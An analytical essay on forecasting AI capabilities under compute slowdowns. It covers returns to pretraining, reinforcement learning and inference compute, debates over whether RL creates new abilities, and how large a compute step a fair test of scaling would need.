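Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the direct effect of training compute from the effect of better methods. Their model starts with two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is the compute multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, E is the compute a company uses for experiments. More experiments improve methods faster, while β represents how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that of E.

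Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025. If training and experiments kept constant shares of that compute, each percentage increase in effective compute must have lengthened the horizon by the same percentage throughout. This gives

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute with unchanged methods. If compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon halves too.

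Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes. Its value is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same methods lengthens the horizon by

10^0.454 ≈ 2.8 times

At OpenAI, the horizon grew roughly tenfold for each tenfold increase in total research compute. Larger training runs account for a factor of 2.8 of that growth, and better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. In this model, most of the benefit of compute comes from the experiments it makes possible.

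A single slope for all the models explains 91 per cent of the variation within families, and 95 per cent after a correction for models trained on too little text for their size. The largest models still fall slightly below the line. The researchers call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families. They also inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does.

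Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that the horizon at 50 per cent reliability will reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

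An alternative version, in which the return to compute declines as models grow, fits the data slightly better. In that version, the 50 per cent horizon reaches one week after a delay of seven years instead of two. The delays therefore depend heavily on a slight bend in the data, and two model families are too few to establish whether that bend is real.

Vladimir Nesov estimates that growth in pretraining compute will slow from 3.9 to 2.2 times a year after 2028. If total research compute follows that path, the same rule would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 12 months. If budgets stopped growing and compute increased only 1.4 times a year, the doubling time would be about 28 months.

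The model's main weakness is its assumption that only a lack of compute holds back research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. AI systems that do much of the research themselves could change the result far more, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do not cause a runaway acceleration. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI assistance already matters, which would make the predicted delays too long.

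### What tenfold effective compute buys

Redwood Research offers a more intuitive estimate for AI systems that are already close to the best human professionals. For each tenfold increase in effective compute, a developer could run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, and each copy's rank among human professionals would improve 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. An alternative version measures the gain in capability as 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. Redwood Research prefers this version in general, but suspects that ranks may better describe progress around the top of the human range.

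The figure of 1.2 is based largely on exam results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on several tests, with an estimated 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons with brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations instead. Redwood Research calls the exercise speculative, and the exam results come from weaker models than the ones being predicted. The estimate implies a gain of 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations from the expected 20- to 30-fold growth in effective pretraining compute between 2026 and 2028, along with more and faster copies.

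### The step from 2026 to 2028

The ECI and the time horizon allow a more definite forecast for mid-2026 to mid-2028. The first two rows below use the returns measured within model families, which are 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and an ε of 0.454. The other two extend the trends over time, in which the ECI rises 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. In the last row, both trends are 1.4 times as fast, which was the acceleration at Anthropic when METR included other companies' models.

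| Assumption | Gain in ECI | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times the raw compute with the methods of 2026 | 9 points | 3.4 times |
| 20 times the effective compute, from pretraining only | 10 points | 3.9 times |
| Present trends continue | 28 points | 11 times |
| Trends become 1.4 times as fast | 39 points | 28 times |

The best model of 2028 should therefore score about 28 points higher on the ECI than the best model of mid-2026 (range 10 to 39). Its time horizon should be about 11 times as long (range 4 to 28), though METR would need much longer tasks to confirm that.

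Raw compute should account for only part of this. With unchanged methods, a 15-fold increase in compute should add about 9 ECI points and make the horizon 3.4 times as long. The increase could be anywhere from 6-fold to 40-fold, which would multiply the horizon by 2.3 to 5.3. The ECI gain could be anywhere from 4 to 24 points, because the return per tenfold increase in compute is also uncertain.

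## Accounting for reinforcement learning and inference compute

The loss formulas and the estimate of 2e28 FLOP for 2028 cover only pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning by the finished model. Both raise test scores, so anyone who leaves them out of a comparison will credit their effects to pretraining.

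### How RL on checkable tasks works

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reinforcement learning method. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program checks the answer against a known solution or a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, often 16, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt scores 0.75 above it and a failed one 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the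 model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

No person has to write or grade the answers, so a developer can keep adding compute as long as it has suitable problems. Epoch AI estimates that, from about September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. It also cost far less, because post-training still used so little compute.

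### Why the first increases were cheap

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1, its first reasoning model, to o3.

If RL already takes a share s of training compute, using ten times as much compute for RL multiplies the total by 1 + 9s, provided pretraining compute stays the same.

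| RL's share before | Growth in total training compute | RL's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.09 times | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.9 times | 53 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.5 times | 91 per cent |

A developer that starts with 1 per cent of its training compute in RL can multiply its RL compute by 100 while only doubling the total. The next tenfold increase in RL compute adds about four and a half times as much compute as all the training before it. Cutting pretraining doesn't help much by then, since a developer with 50 per cent of its compute in RL could at most double that share by eliminating pretraining.

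Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL would go from 1 per cent of total training compute to about half in eight months. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which takes almost two years to increase tenfold at a growth rate of 3.5 times a year.

At least one company may have reached that point in 2025. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 as showing about equal amounts of RL and pretraining. In October he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

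Epoch AI's compute estimates do not fit this reading of the chart well. Epoch estimates 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5e26 for Grok 4. If xAI had started from a base model of Grok 3's size and added an equal amount of RL compute, Grok 4's total would be about 9e26. Perhaps the base model was smaller or the estimate is too low. The chart may also be based on chip-hours, which overstate RL's share of operations if chips sit idle more during RL than during pretraining.

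### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the most systematic public study of RL scaling, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their recipe has a B of about 2, so the model has made 10 per cent of its gain at a third of C_mid, 90 per cent at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a single tenfold increase in compute. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase keeps cutting the excess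 loss by about a third.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. This is good evidence that performance in a stable RL run is predictable, at least on new problems like those used in training.

But the ceiling is not fixed. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A plateau in one run therefore does not show that RL in general has stopped working, since the recipe or the base model may be the cause. The experiments were also small. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra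 could complete 100,000 GPU-hours in one hour.

Plateaus are also hard to predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line, against the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 training steps. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, with nearly twice the compute, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both formulas were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics. Meta reports straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but a developer cannot tell from such a line how far away the ceiling is. Meta's figures also come from the model's training problems, where gains may be larger than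 on new ones.

Pretraining affects how much a developer gets from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them examples of reasoning and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after a given amount of RL well. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

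Shen and colleagues also found that, for a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total compute budget grew. If frontier models behave similarly, developers have good reason to use a larger share for RL as their budgets grow, but they also need pretraining to get the most out of RL. The chess models are far too small to be used to estimate the best share in 2028.

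### What a gain from RL costs

Ord's estimate of how much RL compute a given improvement requires starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with about 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with about 100 times as much RL compute. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the RL compute.

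A later chart for o3 supports this, since the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL increased by four orders of magnitude. The rule also implies that ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Ord finds roughly this difference between o1 and o3, and again between o3 and GPT-5. The second comparison is weaker evidence because he infers the amount of RL in GPT-5 from the pattern he is testing.

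He then extends the rule to pretraining. Earlier studies suggest that using 100 times as much training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, helps about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his rule, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He thinks developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million, which is impossible in the foreseeable future.

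Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the slope for their recipe was more than twice that for GRPO. If OpenAI's RL improved as much, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take only about 100 times as much RL compute, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

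Ord's argument about cost is better supported than his estimate that RL compute must grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation. The table above shows that RL becomes expensive once it reaches half of training compute, however steeply performance rises with RL compute. The millionfold estimate depends on mathematics scores from two early models and a rough conversion between pretraining and inference, so it could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

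### Whether RL creates abilities

If RL only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, pretraining sets a limit on what RL can achieve. If RL can create new abilities, it could continue to improve models after pretraining slows down. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a pass@k of

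1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2 per cent of the time. After RL, the model solves one of them 60 per cent of the time and never solves the other, so its average single-attempt score rises from 2 to 30 per cent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.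 The base models could already produce the RL-trained models' solutions. Distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve, because a stronger teacher supplied new ways of reasoning.

In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* drew a pessimistic conclusion from data by Yue and colleagues, in which the base model caught up with the RL-trained model after fewer attempts as RL training increased. It suggests that the score where the two models meet might limit even a much stronger RL-trained model. It also cites an experiment in which 1,000 examples of reasoning were enough to bring ordinary models close to RL-trained ones, which would be surprising if RL had taught the latter much that was new.

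Longer training gave a different result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL reported solution strategies that the base model did not have.

Several papers from 2026 help explain the conflict. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@256 is a poor way to detect new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can barely raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the problems raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while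 pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Cheng and colleagues found that the same RL run can widen the range of problems a model can solve on one task and narrow it on another. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the score with 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. On the 2024 AIME problems, the single-attempt score rose but the score with 1,024 attempts fell. The RL-trained model also used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with the base model's 3.24, yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in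 the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, since the base model might have used them in a larger sample.

The chess experiments support the same conclusion. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never made, along with some wrong ones.

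Whether an ability counts as new is partly a matter of definition. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so in a strict sense RL can only make existing answers more likely. This can still matter a great deal. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes long solutions reachable by improving their individual steps, because errors at each step compound. For a user, the ability to finish such a task is new even though each step relies on an existing skill.

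The 2026 results indicate that RL can enlarge the range of problems a model can solve, but does not do so reliably. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that RL sharpens a model's choices on tasks it can already do and may unlock new behaviour on tasks just beyond them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both 1 and 256 attempts, but its method relies on a teacher's guidance for the hardest problems, so the gains do not come from RL alone. The evidence suggests that a strong base model is valuable for RL, but it cannot show where the limit lies for the largest models, because nearly all of it comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and little RL by frontier standards.

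### Inference compute

Longer reasoning raises scores without further training. According to Ord, scores commonly rise from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times the inference compute, although on some tests they level off earlier. He also argues that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning. In his example, RL gave a smaller direct boost and also enabled the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Training took only about 1 per cent more compute, but each answer that used the extra tokens took about 30 times as much.

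A developer trains a model once but needs compute for inference every time someone uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, the size Vladimir Nesov assumes for the largest models of 2026, therefore needs 2.6e15 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 7.8e16 FLOP for one of 30,000. At a billion answers a day, inference would use as much compute as the model's 1.3e27 FLOP pretraining run in 500 days if the answers were short and in 17 days if they were long.

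The cost of reaching a fixed score falls quickly, however. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Costs may fall more slowly in practical work, because small distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

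Falling prices make a given ability affordable sooner, but the newest abilities can still be expensive at first. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models work productively for longer, and that hard tasks often require many steps.

### Three separate accounts

Suppose a developer trains two models with 1e27 FLOP of pretraining each. The first also gets 1e25 FLOP of RL and writes 1,000 tokens per task. The second gets 1e27 FLOP of RL and writes 30,000 tokens per task. Total training compute only doubles, so a chart of scores against that total would show a large gain from a small increase in compute, and a chart against pretraining compute would show the same gain from no increase. Neither chart would show that RL compute grew 100-fold and tokens per task grew 30-fold.

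A fair comparison therefore needs three figures for each model:

- **Pretraining:** the operations performed, with the number of active parameters and training tokens if the developer discloses them.
- **RL:** the operations used to generate attempts as well as to learn from them. By the usual count, a token costs two operations per active parameter to generate and six more if the model trains on it once. Attempts that the developer discards still cost the first two.
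- **Inference:** the tokens used per task, including all attempts if the model had several, and the cost per task. A score from one attempt is not comparable with the best of 16.

The separation also affects the forecast for 2028. The central estimate of 2e28 FLOP is for pretraining alone. If the developer adds an equal amount of RL, it needs 4e28, and therefore either another three months on the same 3 GW or a second system of that size. If it has only 2e28 for both and divides it equally, pretraining gets 1e28. That is about 500 times GPT-4's compute instead of 1,000, and 8 times the largest run of mid-2026 instead of 15. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents and enough text, halving the pretraining compute raises the excess loss by about 13 per cent. The finished model might still be better than one trained without RL, but its base model would be worse than forecast even if the scaling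 law held exactly.

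## Deciding in advance what would count as a negative result

Toby Ord distinguishes three things people call scaling: the scaling law, which is the measured relationship between compute and the error in predicting text; how fast companies enlarge their pretraining runs; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. He accepts that the law may hold without any bend in the curve. But he thinks annual growth in pretraining compute has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thinks each tenfold increase now brings less practical benefit, possibly because developers have already used all the books and can only add material like Reddit comments. A chart showing a steady fall in prediction error would not refute either claim.

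### Four disappointing outcomes

Suppose a developer plans a pretraining run with 15 times the compute of its last one. The developer could be disappointed in four ways, each with different implications.

A loss above the predicted curve would be a negative result about the scaling law. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 15 times the compute should cut the excess loss by 38 per cent. If the cut is only 21 per cent, the exponent is half the predicted value, and a forecaster should expect less from every later increase in pretraining compute.

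The loss could also match the scaling curve while the model's abilities fall short of the forecast. Scaling laws describe training on random samples from a fixed body of text, and the text a developer adds last may be worse than the rest. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* asked what a model learns from such text, since its loss might fall anyway. Another reader replied that the world contains a huge number of individually rare things. More text gives the model more examples of them, even if no single document is new in substance. Both points can be true, because a model that gets better at predicting rare details may hardly improve at repairing software. Such a shortfall is a negative result about the link between loss and abilities. It should lower forecasts of abilities but not of loss, and better data or post-training might reverse it.

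In the third case, abilities improve as predicted but aren't worth the price. In one of the original graphs that Ord discusses in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what customers pay for the improvement. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* considered valuing a task at the human working time it saves, so that doubling a model's time horizon doubles its value and justifies at most twice the cost. The participant found this too simple, and nobody in the exchange had good evidence on how value grows with ability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon only 2.8 times as long. Under the simple valuation, the larger model would then need several times as much use to pay for itself.

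Finally, the developer might not do the larger run, because it lacks chips or money or has paused for safety reasons. There is then no result to interpret, so the forecaster should lower the expected compute but leave the expected return on each tenfold increase unchanged. The larger run may also come later. Ord expects developers to return partly to pretraining once RL and longer reasoning have become similarly expensive to extend.

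| Outcome | Negative result about scaling? | What a forecaster should change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ends above its curve | Yes, about the scaling law | Expect less from all later increases in pretraining |
| Loss is on the curve, abilities are not | Yes, about the link from loss to abilities | Lower the forecast of abilities, keep the forecast of loss |
| Abilities improve as predicted but do not pay | No | Expect compute to grow more slowly |
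| Nobody builds the larger run | No, because there is no result | Lower the forecast of compute only |

People confuse these outcomes partly because one leads to another. If larger models aren't profitable, companies stop building them, and outsiders see a cancelled project without learning the reason. According to Transformer, companies were reportedly no longer seeing "sufficient returns" in late 2024, which could mean financial returns, improvements in the models, or both.

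Even a confirmed negative result would remove only part of the expected progress. A 15-fold increase in raw compute should add about 9 of the 28 ECI points expected between 2026 and 2028. If the return on compute halved and everything else continued as before, the total gain would fall to about 23 points, and the time horizon would grow about 6-fold instead of 11-fold.

### What a fair test needs

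A disappointing model is evidence against scaling only if researchers can rule out the other common explanations. To do that, they need a prediction recorded beforehand, a known ratio of compute between the models being compared, comparable methods and post-training, enough data, a training run without serious faults, and a measure on which scores can still rise.

The prediction should name the formula, the test and the size of the shortfall that would count as a negative result. Otherwise the developer can later pick whichever formula fits the outcome. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* explains that curves built from several power laws look almost the same over a narrow range of small models, so a little noise in the measurements can produce a large error in the extrapolation. The paper's method is designed to avoid this, but it was still off by 5.89 per cent on average for held-out models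 in Pythia, a public family of language models, and by 10.22 per cent for a second version of the family trained on text without duplicates. The prediction should therefore also state the formula's past error on models it was not fitted to.

The published loss formulas are too uncertain to serve as the prediction. The three fits of the Chinchilla formula predict that loss will fall by between 0.045 and 0.085 from GPT-4's compute to 2e28 FLOP. A fall of 0.045 would therefore be a full success under one fit but only about half the predicted return under another. A developer has to fit the formula to its own smaller models instead.

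To judge whether scaling is working, we need to know how each model's compute was divided between model size and training text, as well as the total. Compared with a compute-optimal model of GPT-4's size, a model a third as large trained on ten times as much text uses 3.3 times the compute, but by the refitted formula its excess loss is only 4 per cent lower. The best split of the same compute would have lowered it by 19 per cent. Anyone who compared only the compute totals would mistake the effect of a poor split for a near-failure of scaling.

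Post-training can produce an error in either direction, since it can move the ECI almost as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that developers' practice of training on tasks like those in the test makes scores look more predictable but distorts comparisons between older and newer models. In the cleanest comparison, both base models get the same post-training and the same number of tokens per task.

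Data will be the hardest condition to meet. Vladimir Nesov's figures imply that the 2028 run will need several times as much unique text as developers have, so a test at that scale will measure the combined effect of more compute and repeated text. The prediction can allow for this. For the planned increase in compute from 2026 to 2028, including the gain from sparsity, the estimated cut in excess loss is 45 per cent with enough unique text and 38 per cent if repeating text adds nothing. If the exponent halved, the cut would be only 26 per cent. If Nesov is right about the supply of text, the shortage is too small to be mistaken for a halved exponent. With half as much text, the two would be harder to tell apart.

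Faults in the run are easier to recognise if the developer also trains models of intermediate size. If these fall further behind the curve as they get larger, scaling itself is a likely cause. If they stay on the curve and only the largest model misses it, the developer should first look for a mistake in that model's run. Even a gradual bend isn't conclusive. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* points out that leaving the training settings unchanged as models grow can bend the curve in much the same way.

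The last requirement is a suitable measure. Epoch AI converts ECI values into expected scores on individual benchmarks and finds that some scores rise steeply over a small range of ability, which suggests that those benchmarks will saturate quickly. Scores on other benchmarks rise more gradually, so those benchmarks can distinguish models over a wider range. Another option is to measure the probability a model assigns to a known correct solution, which changes even when the model never solves the problem by itself.

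Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this option along with more familiar ones. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. They set aside the model trained with the most compute and tried to predict its pass rate from the others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predictions from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When they predicted from the probability of a known solution instead, the fitted constants were stable even if they used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but the predictions were no more accurate overall.

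Outsiders can check very little of this. They see scores, prices and release dates, and can record their own predictions. But compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Even for GPT-4, the best-studied case, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, a more than fivefold range. Outsiders almost never learn the loss, the training text or the settings. Companies don't have to release a model that turned out badly, so public comparisons may miss the runs that would count against scaling. Open model families such as Llama meet more of the conditions, but they are far smaller than the largest closed models.

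### How large a step the test requires

A small increase in compute brings a small expected gain, which ordinary differences between models can hide. The calculation below estimates how large the increase has to be for the gain to be detectable.

Let b be the gain that the earlier trend predicts for each tenfold increase in compute, and let s be the standard deviation of individual models around that trend. Compare one model at each end of an increase of x orders of magnitude. The trend predicts a gain of b × x. If the return has halved, the shortfall is b × x ÷ 2. Both models deviate from the trend by chance, so the standard error of the difference between them is s × √2. A common standard of evidence is a shortfall of two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about one time in 40. This requires

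b × x ÷ 2 = 2 × √2 × s

and therefore

x ≈ 5.7 × s ÷ b

The required step depends only on s/b, the scatter as a share of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that the forecaster knows b and the compute ratio exactly, that the two models' deviations are independent and equally large on average, and that the test meets all the other conditions.

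| s/b | What it resembles | Orders of magnitude needed | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A composite index and nearly identical methods | 1.1 | 14 times |
| 0.25 | Measurement error alone on GPQA Diamond | 1.4 | 26 times |
| 0.4 | Two versions of one Llama model on GPQA Diamond | 2.3 | 180 times |
| 0.5 | Somewhat different methods | 2.8 | 680 times |
| 0.7 | Models from several developers on GPQA Diamond | 4.0 | 9,000 times |

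The examples come mostly from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that, above 1e24 FLOP, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. On MATH Level 5 the gain is about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier. Epoch AI typically lists a measurement error of around 3 points for a GPQA Diamond score, or a quarter of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

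Actual models differ by more than that. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same estimated training compute, yet they score 38 and 45 per cent. That suggests a scatter of about 5 points, although measurement error could explain much of the gap. In Epoch AI's table, ten models from several developers, trained with between 1e24 and 4e25 FLOP, scatter by about 8 points around a line with the slope of 12. In the most striking case, DeepSeek-V2 scores 42 per cent, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 33 per cent with about 20 times the compute.

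The ECI is more precise because it combines many tests. Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for four leading models of 2024 and 2025 correspond to standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5 points. With a gain of 8 points for each tenfold increase, measurement error alone gives an s/b between 0.1 and 0.2. An s/b of 0.2 therefore leaves little room for differences in methods and is realistic only for a developer comparing its own models.

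Testing more models makes the trend more certain but doesn't make an individual model's score more predictable. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates ranges that should contain a model's score 95 per cent of the time. These ranges are wide mainly because scores really do vary, not because the fitted trend is uncertain. They are widest on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

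Some of the assumptions are too favourable. A forecaster who uses a step of exactly the required size would miss a halved return half the time, because the measured shortfall is as likely to be below two standard errors as above. To catch it about five times in six, the expected shortfall has to be three standard errors, which raises the required step at an s/b of 0.2 from 14-fold to 50-fold. Uncertainty about compute also raises the required step, from 14-fold to about 45-fold if the compute ratio between the two models could easily be wrong by a factor of two, as it could for most closed models.

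Uncertainty about b is worse, because the error it causes grows with the step. If the standard error of b is a quarter of b, two standard errors of the predicted gain are always half the gain, and no step is large enough. Current public estimates are about that uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that three Llama families gained 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 on their capability scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The standard deviation of these slopes is 25 per cent of their mean. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the slope on smaller models trained with the same methods as the large one.

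Averaging four comparable models at each end halves the required number of orders of magnitude, so a 14-fold step shrinks to a fourfold one. But this works only if the models' deviations are independent, and models from one company usually share data and methods.

The size of the step is also limited. If the limit that Schaeffer and colleagues found for small models also applies at the frontier, predictions from compute are reliable over at most about two orders of magnitude. Within that range, a test can detect a halved return only if s/b is below about 0.35. This rules out comparing different developers' models on a single benchmark.

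### When a clear result could arrive

Nesov's projected runs show when the largest models will be far enough apart in compute. The table starts from the largest models of mid-2026, at 1.3e27 FLOP. It also assumes it will take one year for the developer to learn to use a new system well and for others to test the model.

| Year of model | Compute relative to 2026 | Largest s/b at which a halved return would show | Earliest clear result |
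|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.6 times | 0.12 | 2028 |
| 2028 | 15 times | 0.21 | 2029 |
| 2029 | 62 times | 0.32 | 2030 |
| 2030 | 77 times | 0.33 | 2031 |
| 2031 | 170 times | 0.39 | 2032 |

An s/b of 0.2 requires a 14-fold step. The 2028 run is just large enough for that, and a clear result could come in 2029. Outsiders who know the compute ratio only to within a factor of two need the 2029 run and would have to wait until 2030 for a result. At an s/b of 0.5, even the 2031 run is too small by a factor of four. If compute then grows by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 a year, a large enough run would take place in 2033 or 2034.

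These dates are more likely to slip than to come early. The step to 2028 could be from 6-fold to 40-fold, and 6-fold would not be enough. If developers train in BF16 throughout, the step to 2029 is only about 28-fold instead of 62-fold. Nesov also wrote in the comments on *Slowdown After 2028* that 5 GW sites for a single company might not appear until 2029 to 2031.

The year allowed for learning may be too short. A reader of the same post pointed out that AI progress lags behind compute because developers need time to set up the infrastructure for much larger runs, avoid mistakes and find the data. He expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. His estimate also includes a delay before research on methods slows down, so it is a rough upper limit on the lag for a single run. With a lag of three years, the 2028 run would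 give a clear result in 2031.

If we measure progress from GPT-4, a good or bad result would show the combined effect of compute, methods, data and post-training, because almost everything about the models will have changed by 2028. GPT-4 looks like a more convenient starting point only because of the size of the gap. The 2028 run should use about 950 times as much compute, which is enough even at an s/b of 0.5.

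A developer can measure returns to compute without waiting for two generations of models. When it trains its largest model, it can train a second one with the same methods and a fourteenth of the compute, which adds only 7 per cent to the total. A company that did this in 2026 could already know whether returns held up to about 1e27 FLOP, and it would know whether they held from there to 2e28 as soon as the 2028 run finished. The dates in the table apply to people who rely on successive public models.

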